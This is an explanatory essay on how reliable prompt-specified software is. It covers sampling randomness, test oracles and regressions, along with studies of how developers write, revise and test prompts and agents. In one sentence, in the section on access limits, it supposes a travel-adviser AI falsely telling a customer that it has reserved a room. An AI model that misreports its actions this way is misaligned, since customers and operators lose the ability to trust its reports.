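# Reliability of software whose behaviour is specified by prompts rather than tests

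## What it means to specify software with a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes text and generates a continuation of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers and sell access to them, so that a developer's application can send text over the internet and get text back. Customer-service chatbots work this way, as do tools that turn meeting transcripts into to-do lists. Their developers determine what the application will answer mostly by writing instructions in English or another ordinary language rather than code, and the application sends these instructions to the model along with each user's request. Developers call the text sent to the model a *prompt*, but they usually use the word to mean only their own standing instructions. The practice is spreading quickly. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with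 Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang et al., 2026) cites a 2025 GitHub report that counted 700,000 new projects built on language-model interfaces, 178% more than a year earlier.

An ordinary program passes or fails its tests, and running them again usually gives the same result. For software that depends on a prompt, it is much less clear what would count as a test, or what passing it would prove.

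### One request to a travel adviser

Suppose a developer builds a travel adviser, using a prompt modelled on one that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine in *What Prompts Don't Say*. She instructs the model to act as a trip adviser, keep a friendly tone, fit recommendations to the user's budget and interests, clarify ambiguous preferences and stay away from bookings. A user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July.

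Ordinary code joins that sentence to the developer's prompt before sending it to the model. This surrounding code, called the *harness*, builds the model's input, reads the output, and runs any tools, such as a weather lookup. It can also add other material, as in Liang and colleagues' example of a travel chatbot whose code fetches the customer's details from a database and pastes them into the prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, compares the developer's message to a function in a programming language and the user's message to the function's arguments. The comparison describes the division of labour well but the mechanics less well, because the model receives both messages as text and prioritises the developer's only as far as its training makes it do so.

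The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The software adds that token to the text and the process repeats. Suppose that after "Day 1:" the model gives Beijing a probability of 0.7 and Shanghai 0.2 (the figures are invented). Most runs will start in Beijing, but about one in five will start in Shanghai, and the rest of the answer will be generated from that different start.

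Many models have a temperature setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Outputs from commercial services still vary at zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Developers can no longer tune the temperature on some current models. Anthropic, for example, tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out of their requests.

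When the answer is complete, the harness reads it. A plain chat window only has to display the text, but OpenAI warns that the output may be a list that includes tool calls and other items. If the application draws the route on a map, its code has to find the cities and dates in the answer, so the developer asks for structured output, a fixed format with named fields. The format doesn't guarantee that the contents are correct, so the field for Monday's museum may name one that is closed on Mondays.

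### Which prompts are programs

*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, defines a *prompt program* as a prompt that accepts variable inputs, runs inside an application or other code, and relies on a model to interpret it. The paper distinguishes this from typing a question into ChatGPT, because someone writes a prompt program in advance and it runs later on inputs its author has not seen. The definition covers chatbots, and it also covers agents, which are applications where the model can call tools and act on what they return.

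It leaves out the developer who pastes an error message into a chat and asks what went wrong. That prompt has one input and one reader, who notices if the answer is poor and asks again. As Yang and colleagues observe, a one-off prompt succeeds once it produces a single satisfactory response. The travel adviser's answers, by contrast, go to the customer without anyone reading them first.

Using a model to write code is also different from specifying software with a prompt. A coding assistant produces a program in a language such as Python or Java, which can then run without the model. A developer can read the program, test it and keep using it unchanged for ten years. In a prompt program, the model does the work again on every request.

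The criterion about inputs is what matters for reliability, and it applies whether or not a prompt is called a program. The term is open to doubt because the designers of a programming language define what each statement means, while no document defines what a model will do with "be friendly". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that natural language introduces ambiguity and reduces precision. Their paper opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who suspected in 1979 that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as difficult to make as to use.

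### Specification, implementation and test

Ordinary software has a document that states what the program should do, the program itself, and tests that compare the program's output with the expected output. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) use "statement specification" for a description of what a task should accomplish, and "solution specification" for whatever lets somebody verify the result. In practice, a solution specification is usually a set of inputs with expected outputs. The document, program and tests are separate, so they can disagree, and a disagreement is useful because it shows that somebody has made a mistake in one of them.

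The line about bookings in the travel adviser's prompt is both a specification and an implementation. It states what the application should do, and the developer also relies on it to produce that behaviour, so she has no separate statement to check it against. If the adviser offers to reserve a hotel, she can see that this conflicts with the line. But if it plans a week in Beijing without mentioning entry rules, nothing in the prompt covers the subject, and whether the answer is wrong depends on what she had in mind.

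Tasks differ in how clearly a prompt can specify them and how easily the user can check the result. Stoica and colleagues give "solve x³ − x = 0" as an easy case, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it back into the equation. A question about how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris is harder, because it doesn't specify which Venice (Italy or California), which Paris (France or Texas) or what means of transport. The user can add these details, but the question still provides no way to verify the answer, and someone who had to ask probably can't tell a wrong figure from a right one. A poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style is the hardest case, because the user may not know what she wants until she reads it. Most of a travel adviser's work falls between the last two examples in difficulty.

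A sufficiently detailed prompt can partly serve as a specification. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, requires a specification to be an explicit, auditable description of intended behaviour. A bare instruction to decide whether some output is correct does not qualify. The review discusses prompts for models that check other software, but the same standard applies here. The ban on bookings meets it, since two people reading the same answer would nearly always agree on whether the adviser had complied, whereas an instruction to be clear and engaging does not. Even with auditable instructions, somebody still has to run the application and compare its behaviour with them.

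Most ordinary programs also have incomplete specifications and tests that miss some paths through the code, as Stoica and colleagues acknowledge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a widely used survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from before the era of language models, reported that most testers in industry had no formal specification and had to check the system's behaviour by hand. Still, a conventional program has a fixed meaning even without tests, and a patient developer can read the code to find out what it will do. Randomness is a separate problem from vagueness, because a specification can be exact about a random system, such as a queue at a counter with known rates of arrival and service. Checking such a system against its specification takes statistics instead of a single comparison. The travel adviser has both a vague specification and random behaviour.

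### Requirements, oracles and checks

The obvious remedy is to write down the missing statement as a list of *requirements*, each of which is one property that the output should have. For a travel adviser, Yang and colleagues consider requirements to remind users about visas, warn them about the weather, suggest sites that are close together and avoid dangerous activities. Some requirements apply only under a condition. For example, a trip within the user's own country needs no visa reminder. *Underspecification* means leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several inconsistent behaviours all satisfy it. The prompt above is underspecified about visas, because an adviser that mentions them and one that never does would both comply.

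Testing a requirement takes an *oracle*, which is the testers' term for whatever decides whether an output meets the requirement. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The test consists of an input (1900), the function, its output (false) and an oracle, which needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. That fact is easy to establish, but nobody has a list of all the correct itineraries for an application that plans seven-day trips to China. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such applications as a distribution instead of a point, because the same query may produce different and equally acceptable answers. A check therefore has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) likewise finds that comparison with one exact expected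 output is much less effective when the output is free text.

When only one answer is correct, as with the currency of the destination, the oracle can still be that exact answer. Code can check rules, such as whether a seven-day plan has seven days. A person can also be the oracle, as when developers judge a prompt by reading some of its outputs. This is *manual inspection*, which developers often call a "vibe check". A language model can also judge the answer against a given criterion. The literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge", and a plainer name is *model grader*.

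Oracles can also be wrong, in two ways that Barr and colleagues distinguish. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let D be the oracle the tester actually has. D is *sound* if every behaviour a that it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is *complete* if it accepts every correct behaviour, G(a) ⇒ D(a). A rule that passes an answer if and only if it contains the word "visa" is not sound, because it accepts "you will not need a visa" for a traveller who does need one. It is also not complete, because it rejects an answer that correctly explains the "entry permit" a traveller needs without using the word "visa".

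An *automated check* runs the application on a stored input and judges the output with an oracle that needs no person. An *evaluation set* is a stored collection of inputs with expected outputs or criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each entry a task and each attempt at it a trial, and recommends several trials per task because outputs vary between runs. The travel adviser's evaluation set might hold forty past requests, each with the requirements that apply to it.

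Such a set is useful when something changes. Suppose users complain about long answers, and the developer adds an instruction to stay under 200 words. The answers get shorter, but a third of them no longer include the visa reminder. This is a *regression*, which means that the application fails on a case or requirement it handled correctly before a change. Smaller edits can matter too. *Prompt sensitivity* is the change in output or score when somebody rewords or reformats a prompt without altering its meaning.

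The provider can also cause a regression by changing the model. A *model version* is one fixed release of a model. OpenAI calls it a snapshot and puts the date in its name, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A name without a date may later point to a different version. Even snapshots from the same family can produce different results, so OpenAI advises developers to pin applications to a dated snapshot.

### Reliability and average accuracy

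Engineers define *reliability* as the probability that software operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment, in the 1991 wording of the American National Standards Institute reproduced in *Software Reliability Theory*. The travel adviser's reliability is therefore undefined until somebody specifies what counts as a failure, the period and the environment. Omitting a visa reminder or recommending a restaurant that closed last year might count as failures. If the adviser replies that it cannot confirm the entry rules and refers the user to a human agent, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count that as a success. The period might be a month or a thousand conversations. The environment includes who the users are, what languages they write in and which model version answers them. Pan and colleagues also ask for documented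 evidence, which in their view supports a claim only about the exact configuration tested. After a change of prompt, model or tool, the affected parts need testing again.

The definition was developed for ordinary code. Such code does not wear out, so a failure, according to IEEE's *Software Reliability*, occurs when a particular input or condition triggers a fault that has been there since the code was written. The travel adviser can handle a request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday without any line of the prompt being at fault. We can still estimate how often it fails, but trying to find and remove a fault is less likely to help.

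Tests of language models usually measure average accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this number does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. It also gives a formatting error the same weight as a deleted file.

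Two imaginary travel advisers are both 90% accurate but fail in different ways. Adviser A always succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and always fails on the other ten, which all involve entering the same country twice. Adviser B fails one time in ten on every request. If a developer picks a request at random and sends it ten times, A gets all ten right with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A's developer can pass the double-entry trips to a human agent, but B's developer can't do the same because B's failures aren't confined to one kind of trip.

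Rabanser and colleagues measure this with what they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, let p be the fraction of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Adviser A scores 1 and adviser B, with enough runs, scores about 0.64. An adviser that failed every time would also score 1, so the measure has to be used alongside accuracy. They tested 15 models on twelve metrics, including this one, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

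If the harness stays fixed, the travel adviser's answer depends on the prompt, the user's input, the model version and the random draw. The developer controls the prompt, but users can type anything, including requests she never thought of. The provider releases new model versions and eventually withdraws old ones, so pinning a version only delays the change. The harness can change too, but much of it is ordinary code, which she can test as usual.

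## How developers write and revise prompts

Developers mostly write prompts by trial and error. They draft a basic prompt, run it on a few inputs, read the outputs, edit the prompt when they dislike something, and run it again. When Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, more than half said they began with a plain description of the task and how a person would do it. They often added an explicit instruction after a bad output.

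### One fix undoing another

Suppose the travel adviser's developer tries her prompt on three requests: a week in China, a weekend in Rome with children, and a week in Japan. The China answer includes the claim that no visa is needed, which is true only for some passports. She guesses that the answer assumes a particular nationality, so she adds a line to the prompt: "Ask which passport the traveller holds before giving visa advice." She runs the China request again, and the answer now includes a question about the passport.

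A few days later a colleague complains that the adviser asks too many questions. His request for a week in Japan produced four questions and no plan. The developer adds another line: "Give a full plan straight away, without asking questions first." She reruns the Japan request, gets a plan, skims the Rome answer and moves on. The China answer now lacks the passport question and again assumes a nationality, but she doesn't notice because she hasn't rerun that request since fixing it. The prompt also contains two lines that the model cannot both obey, and it may handle the conflict differently from run to run.

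The developer responded to the visa fault by adding a sentence to the prompt, without writing a test. A careful programmer fixing the same fault in ordinary code would have written a test for it, and that test would now fail.

The loop still has advantages. Editing a prompt takes a minute and requires no training data, so a developer can learn in an afternoon whether a model can do the job. Reading outputs also teaches her what she wants. The travel adviser's developer, for example, had no opinion about passports until she read a wrong answer. One developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed said that about 80% of the requirements came from observation and only 20% were known at the start. Five of the interviewed developers added features after seeing that the model could do more than they had expected.

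van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, defend informal inspection on similar grounds. They interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 described starting with "vibe checks". One of them noted what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned the notes into written criteria. The authors regard such checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and not as bad practice. That is persuasive for the first few rounds, when there is little to break. By the thirtieth edit there may be 29 earlier fixes to protect, and reading three answers checks very few of them.

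### What developers report

Liang and colleagues recruited their 20 developers from large technology companies, start-ups, universities and open-source projects. The median participant had written ten prompt programs. Each interview lasted 45 minutes and focused on a recent prompt, which 17 of the 20 had open during the interview. The researchers then sent their draft findings to the participants and one outside expert. The nine people who replied broadly agreed with the findings.

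To edit a prompt sensibly, a developer has to predict how the model will respond to the new wording. Programmers normally get better at this kind of prediction with experience, but 11 of the 20 participants, including one who had written 40 prompt programs, said they were not always confident in their predictions. Nine included worked examples in their prompts because they thought this improved the output, while three avoided them because the model imitated the examples too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own models and tasks, which would explain why several participants found little use in published advice on prompting.

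Debugging was mostly guesswork. Programmers can pause ordinary code at a chosen line and inspect its state, but they can't do this with a prompt, and six participants described trying more or less random changes until the fault went away. One had asked the model to explain code in a way a sixth grader could follow, but the explanations were too long. Adding that sixth graders don't really like reading made them shorter, but the developer had no idea why, and so had no reason to expect the change to work on another model. Five participants asked the model to explain its own outputs, although research has found that such explanations may not reflect how the model produced them.

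Eight participants described regressions, often after adding several requirements at once. One said that older instructions would suddenly "deactivate". Another found that the model followed some guidelines but not others, especially where they overlapped or conflicted, as the travel adviser's lines about questions do.

Developers can undo a bad edit by going back to the previous version, but only if they can find it. Seven participants used Git, the standard system for recording changes to code. Others kept versions in text documents, spreadsheets or files with improvised names. Three struggled to remember what they had tried and what it had produced, and two mixed up versions that differed only slightly.

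When an application chains prompts, feeding the output of one into the next, a change to one prompt can break a later one. The travel adviser might use one prompt to summarise the customer's wishes and another to plan the trip from that summary. If somebody edits the first prompt to shorten the summaries, they may omit the budget, and the planning prompt will then produce expensive trips even though nobody has changed it. One participant reported that two edits that each worked well alone could produce terrible results together, for no reason she could explain. She felt rushed to make her changes before her colleagues made theirs, because whoever came later had to repair the combination.

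These interviews show that experienced developers in quite different jobs run into the same problems. The researchers recruited partly through their own social networks, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the problems are. The researchers also didn't compare these developers with others who worked more systematically, so we don't know how many of the failures a better procedure would have prevented. The models date from 2024, and Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, though they think the ambiguity of natural language will remain a problem.

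Researchers have reported similar problems since at least 2023. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) studied ten end users building chatbots from prompts, and found that they edited opportunistically, did little systematic testing and wrote prompts that did not generalise. Inexperience might have explained this, but Parnin and colleagues (2023) heard about the same trial and error from 26 professional developers who were adding AI assistants to products.

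### What version histories record

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, studied prompt changes recorded in Git, which, unlike interviews, don't depend on what developers remember and are willing to tell. They started from an existing collection of prompts in public Python projects and kept the projects with at least 50 stars (a rough measure of popularity), ten contributors and six months of activity. They followed each file's history up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 repositories. Some edits did several things at once, so the researchers labelled 1,463 separate changes by hand. The shares in this table come from the paper, but the examples are invented.

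| Kind of change | What it might be in the travel adviser | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A new line about visas | 30.1% |
| Modification | "Under 300 words" becomes "under 200 words" | 25.5% |
| Rephrasing | "Keep a friendly tone" becomes "be friendly" | 17.4% |
| Removal | The line about bookings goes | 8.8% |
| Formatting | Blank lines now separate the instructions | 7.9% |
| Correction | A misspelt word | 4.9% |
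| Generalisation | A placeholder replaces the word "China" | 2.3% |
| Restructuring | The budget rule moves to the top | 2.0% |

Additions outnumber removals by more than three to one, so prompts tend to grow, mainly by gaining rules. Of the 942 additions, modifications and removals, about 60% concerned instructions or constraints on how to do the task, such as the ban on bookings, and only two altered the statement of the task itself. This is consistent with developers responding to bad outputs by writing rules. The labels are somewhat noisy (on a test sample, the two people assigning them overlapped by 65% on average), but the gap between additions and removals is too wide for that to matter much.

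The researchers also used a language model to classify the commits (saved sets of changes) that changed a prompt. Nearly 60% were part of developing a new feature, 19% were bug fixes, and about 15% tidied existing code. Developers mostly added rules when building features and modified existing rules when fixing bugs. This breakdown is only suggestive, because the classification method had a reported accuracy of 51%.

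Commit messages, where programmers normally explain a change, rarely explain changes to prompts. Of 931 messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those were generic, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about one in fifteen of the total, described what had changed or why. A developer who finds an odd line in the travel adviser's prompt a year later will usually find no explanation in its history. The history also omits any versions that were tried between commits.

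Poor control over prompt edits can have public consequences. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations, according to *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026). In response, xAI promised to publish its prompts and review every change.

Tafreshipour and colleagues also searched for edits that made a prompt contradict itself. A language model flagged 205 candidates, and two of the researchers confirmed 15:

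- Eight were plain contradictions between rules. One prompt wanted chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later said "Keep it short!"
- Four were structural, such as a misplaced closing tag.
- In three, an instruction no longer matched its format. One developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" and left the tag that marked the action as a purchase.

Fifteen cases in 1,262 is about 1%, which is little cause for concern. The true number may be higher, because people checked only what the model had flagged and the definition covers only conflicts in the text, not instructions that interfere with each other when the model runs.

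A much cruder search suggests that opposing instructions often appear in the same prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) searched 407 system prompts of commercial products for opposing phrases. They found language favouring both brevity and thoroughness in 286 prompts, and both "ask clarifying questions" and "do not ask" in 85, which is the travel adviser's problem. They stress that such pairs need not be contradictions, since each instruction may apply to a different situation. Most of the prompts are also unverified leaks.

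Checking whether a prompt edit did what the developer intended requires running the old and new prompts and comparing the results. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried this with 101 projects whose commit messages described a prompt change, and succeeded with seven. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that call the model, or relied on user input and databases that the researchers could not reconstruct. In four of the seven, the output changed as intended, in two it stayed the same, and in one it changed in a way the developer had not asked for. Seven cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The low number is more useful as evidence that public projects seldom keep the material outsiders need to recheck an edit.

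All these projects are public. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, who collected 57,500 prompts from GitHub for *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), warn that enterprise and closed-source projects may use a different mix of prompts. A bank, for example, may also keep better or worse records than a popular open-source project.

### Questions that developers cannot answer

In a follow-up to their interviews, Liang and colleagues studied what developers need to know when changing a prompt. They drew up a list of questions from 16 interviews, refined it by watching eight developers edit their own prompts for up to an hour each, and had 50 developers rate it. The final list has 50 questions.

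Trying fixes for unwanted behaviour was the most common activity, with 81% of developers reporting that they did it often or always. Working out how the prompt behaved after a change and tracking progress over many versions followed, at 69% each. Developers did most of this by hand. One switched back and forth between two outputs in her editor to see what an edit had done. Another, who was building an agent to play a video game, wanted to return to the model used in an earlier run but had forgotten which it was and had to look it up on GitHub. A third copied every change and its results into a spreadsheet, and said that this would be "insane" with a hundred versions.

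The researchers then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list, adding the current developer platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. They found 16 of the 50 questions that no tool in the sample addressed. One was which other parts of a prompt relate to the part being edited, which over 90% of the developers who rated it needed to know often or always. Answering it would have led the travel adviser's developer from her new line about questions to her old one about passports. No tool recorded why somebody had made a change or identified which part of an edit had caused a new behaviour, although 28 helped developers decide what to change in the prompt.

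The percentages should be read with caution because the eight people observed were all graduate students, recruited at first from a course on prompt engineering, and the survey drew partly on a panel run by the software company JetBrains, where about 5% of those invited responded. But the lack of tools matches what van der Maden and colleagues heard in interviews in 2025. Teams there had collected evaluation data and still could not tell whether the prompt, the model, or the component that fetches documents for the model was at fault.

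### Has practice changed since 2024?

Developers can now have a coding agent revise their prompts, which is faster but doesn't ensure that each revision is an improvement. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes researchers using such agents to refine prompts for labelling educational dialogue, and reports that later versions sometimes did worse than earlier ones. It recommends scoring every version on examples set aside for the purpose and keeping the best.

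Much of the other recent evidence concerns the instruction files that tell a coding agent how to work on a particular project, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. People revise these files much as they revise application prompts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two thirds of the instructions that were deleted went in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file, after which the file started growing again. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) likewise found that the most common changes to AGENTS.md files were adding and modifying instructions.

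Companies that sell AI products seem to cut more from their prompts. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat models, and Patsakis and colleagues compared 12 successive releases for the Sonnet models. On average, each release added or removed 1,319 words, for a net gain of 362, which means roughly 840 words were added and 480 removed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the built-in instructions of five coding agents and found that whole passages were similarly added and removed. The total text sent with each request still grew in four of the five, nearly eightfold in OpenAI's Codex.

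Chakrabarti attributes the growth to people forgetting why they added a line. Suppose two lines in the travel adviser's prompt each produce the visa reminder. Deleting either one changes nothing, so both look superfluous, but deleting both loses the reminder. The developer would have to test every combination of lines kept and dropped to be sure which ones she can drop, and n lines have 2ⁿ combinations. For the median file in the study, with 39 instructions, that is about 550 billion. Somebody who remembers what a line was for can skip nearly all of these tests.

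The histories fit that account. Instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged, but the opposite should have happened if developers deleted them mainly because they were out of date. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This is a correlation, as Chakrabarti acknowledges, and part of it may come from maintainers spreading a fixed amount of effort over growing files.

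Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which language models maintained prompts against hidden requirements that code could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Some of the maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there. Later maintainers saw these comments, but the model carrying out the task did not. After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments had about three times as many instructions as the reference prompts, while those with comments had only 1.4% more. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not improve compliance. Human maintainers might behave differently, and only 0.9% of the instructions in the repositories currently come with a reason.

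## How developers check behaviour before release

Before a revised prompt is released, a person usually reads its outputs to decide whether it works well enough. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected some of the most direct evidence on products already in use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some figures are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

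| What respondents reported | Share | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write the prompt entirely by hand | 34% | 53 |
| Developers write it by hand with a model's help | 45% | 53 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| A model grader checks them | 52% | 31 |
| Rules in code check them | 42% | 31 |
| The agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The team has no evaluation set | 75% | 20 (interviews) |

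So 79% write their prompts by hand, with or without a model's help. Only 9% use software that searches for better wording automatically.

The 74% figure is uncertain because it represents only 23 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through a conference, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks. They present their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

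The category "people check the outputs" covers experts, operators and end users, and it includes checking during use as well as before release. One interviewed team has an agent that recommends actions to the engineers who keep a service running, and an engineer decides whether to carry out each one. That counts as human checking even if nobody read any outputs before the agent went live. Respondents could name more than one method, and 39% combined people with a model grader. All the interviewed teams that used graders also kept people involved. In two of these teams, the grader gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

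Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no evaluation set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. These methods all need users, so they find a fault only after someone has encountered it. Four of the other five teams had assembled their evaluation set from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts write the correct answers from scratch.

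The other teams had reasons for not building a set of labelled examples. In regulated fields, where little data is public, collecting and labelling examples can take months. One company adapts its voice agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single set would suit every client. Another team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and the team learns of mistakes only later, from lost money or delayed approvals.

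### Limits in place of tests

These teams still ship, mainly by restricting what the agent can do. One way is to limit the number of steps. If each step had, for illustration, a 98% chance of success independent of the others, a ten-step task would succeed about 82% of the time and a fifty-step task about 36%. Of the survey respondents, 47% stop the agent within five steps. Another way is to fix the order of the tasks in advance, as 16 of the 20 interviewed teams do. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each task.

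Teams also limit what agents can access and change. One agent that investigates software incidents can read the company's systems but not change them, so it writes a bug report and an engineer acts on it. If an agent can make changes, some teams first run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and apply rules in code before any change reaches the live system. Others give the agent only the permissions of the person using it. About half of the deployed agents (52% of 67 answers) mainly serve the company's own employees, who can ask a colleague when something looks wrong.

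Limits on access reduce the damage that bad outputs can do, but not the number of bad outputs. If the travel adviser's ban on bookings is only a line in the prompt, the developer needs to test it, because the model may not follow it. If the harness contains no booking tool, the adviser can't book anything regardless of the prompt, and the developer has one fewer behaviour to check. The adviser could still falsely tell a customer that it had reserved a room, or give wrong visa advice.

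Human approval can stop a bad output if the approver recognises it. Approval also takes time, but 66% of 53 respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer for their products. A customer chatting with the travel adviser expects an answer in seconds, so the developer can't have an expert approve each answer and has to find the faults before release.

### What repositories contain

Public code repositories show which checks developers have automated. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025; updated April 2026) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them, all in Python. The researchers randomly sampled 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and labelled by hand what each one tested. In both groups, around 1% of the tests checked prompts and about 5% checked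 the model itself. Tests of tools, parsers and similar components made up 30% of the sample from frameworks and 39% of the sample from applications.

One per cent is only about four tests in each sample, so the true share could be nearly three times as high and still be very small. A more important limitation is that the figure measures the share of tests, not projects. Ten applications supplied about 70% of all the application tests, and the sample follows those proportions, so a small project that tested its prompt thoroughly would hardly affect the result. The researchers also classified some tests that run a prompt under tools or outputs. For example, one test gives a job description to an agent that retrieves CVs, and a model grader checks that the output names the right company and no other. Such tests use a library called DeepEval, which appeared in only 1.1% of the application tests,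 so counting them as prompt tests would not change the result much.

Hasan and colleagues' sample probably makes testing look more common than it is, because they kept only applications with at least two test files, which cut the number from 1,144 to 439. Some of the excluded projects may have named their test files unconventionally, but many presumably had few tests or none.

A large collection of tests can pass without showing whether the prompt works. Between a fifth and a quarter of the sampled tests used a *test double*, a stand-in for some component, such as a fake model that always returns the same stored reply. The travel adviser's developer might store one itinerary and use it to test the code that draws the route on a map. This test is fast and gives the same result every time, but it would still pass if somebody deleted the prompt, because no model receives it.

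Developers often leave gaps even in testing the code that handles the model's replies. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular agents and identified the harness code that depends on what the model returns, on average about 22% of the lines. They measured *line coverage*, the share of lines that run at least once during the tests. Because a line can produce a wrong result without making any test fail, they also measured the *mutation score*, the share of deliberate faults that the tests detect. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test detects the fault if it passes on the original program and fails on the faulty copy.

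Suppose the travel adviser's harness rejects any plan whose number of days differs from the number requested. The developer tests a seven-day request with a seven-day plan, which the code should accept, and a five-day plan, which it should reject. Together the two tests run every line of the rule, so coverage is 100%. The tool then changes "differs from" to "is less than", and both tests still pass. Only a test with a plan that is too long, say eight days, would catch the fault.

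For code that depends on the model's output, the ten agents averaged 44% line coverage and a mutation score of 34%. About 38% of the deliberate faults were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault. Results varied widely between projects. Kimi Code, a coding agent, reached 93% coverage and a mutation score of 71%, while RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, had 5% and 4%. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that produce realistic fake replies, including sequences of tool calls, which makes it easy to test how the code handles an unusual reply.

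All ten agents were established projects with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub and a working set of tests. The gaps also matter in practice. When Xiong and colleagues used a model to generate extra tests for the code that handles replies, they found 122 bugs, 69 of which the agents' developers had confirmed by the time the paper was submitted. Still, perfect scores on both measures would only show that the harness handles replies correctly, not whether the replies mention visas.

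In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) counted projects instead of individual tests. Of 157 public agent projects with at least 100 stars, 137 (87%) had conventional tests and 78 (50%) had files for evaluation, benchmarking or simulated attacks. Only eight (5%) had tests for *prompt injection* (text in a web page or file that causes the model to do something the user never asked for) and related attacks. Safeguards were much more common. At least 143 projects had some way of requiring approval or authorisation, and at least 107 had sandboxing. This matches what teams told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues in interviews about relying on limits. The researchers recorded only whether a mechanism was present, so an evaluation script that nobody had run for a year would count the same as one that ran every night.

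The figures of half of projects and 1% of tests can both be true, because a project with a thousand ordinary tests and one evaluation script counts fully towards the 50% and adds almost nothing to the 1%. Hasan and colleagues also counted only functions in files that follow the usual naming rule for Python tests, and evaluation scripts often don't. The samples differ too, so the two figures can't show whether testing has grown since 2025.

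### Evaluations kept outside the repository

A company could have no prompt tests in its repository and still evaluate its prompts carefully elsewhere, where a study of repositories would miss the work. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who evaluated prompts in spreadsheets. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person, and scored it out of ten in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet. A data scientist generated responses with different prompts, models and settings, and exported them to an Excel sheet for users to rate.

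Estimates of how common such evaluations are vary with who is asked and what counts as an evaluation. A quarter of the teams in the production interviews had an evaluation set. At Microsoft, 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms and manual testing took up 77% of the effort, according to an earlier study by Nahar and colleagues, as summarised by van der Maden and colleagues. Pan (2025), in *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, cites a LangChain survey in which 52% of organisations ran evaluations offline, away from live users, and 37% ran them on live traffic. LangChain sells evaluation tools, so its respondents may be keener on evaluation than most.

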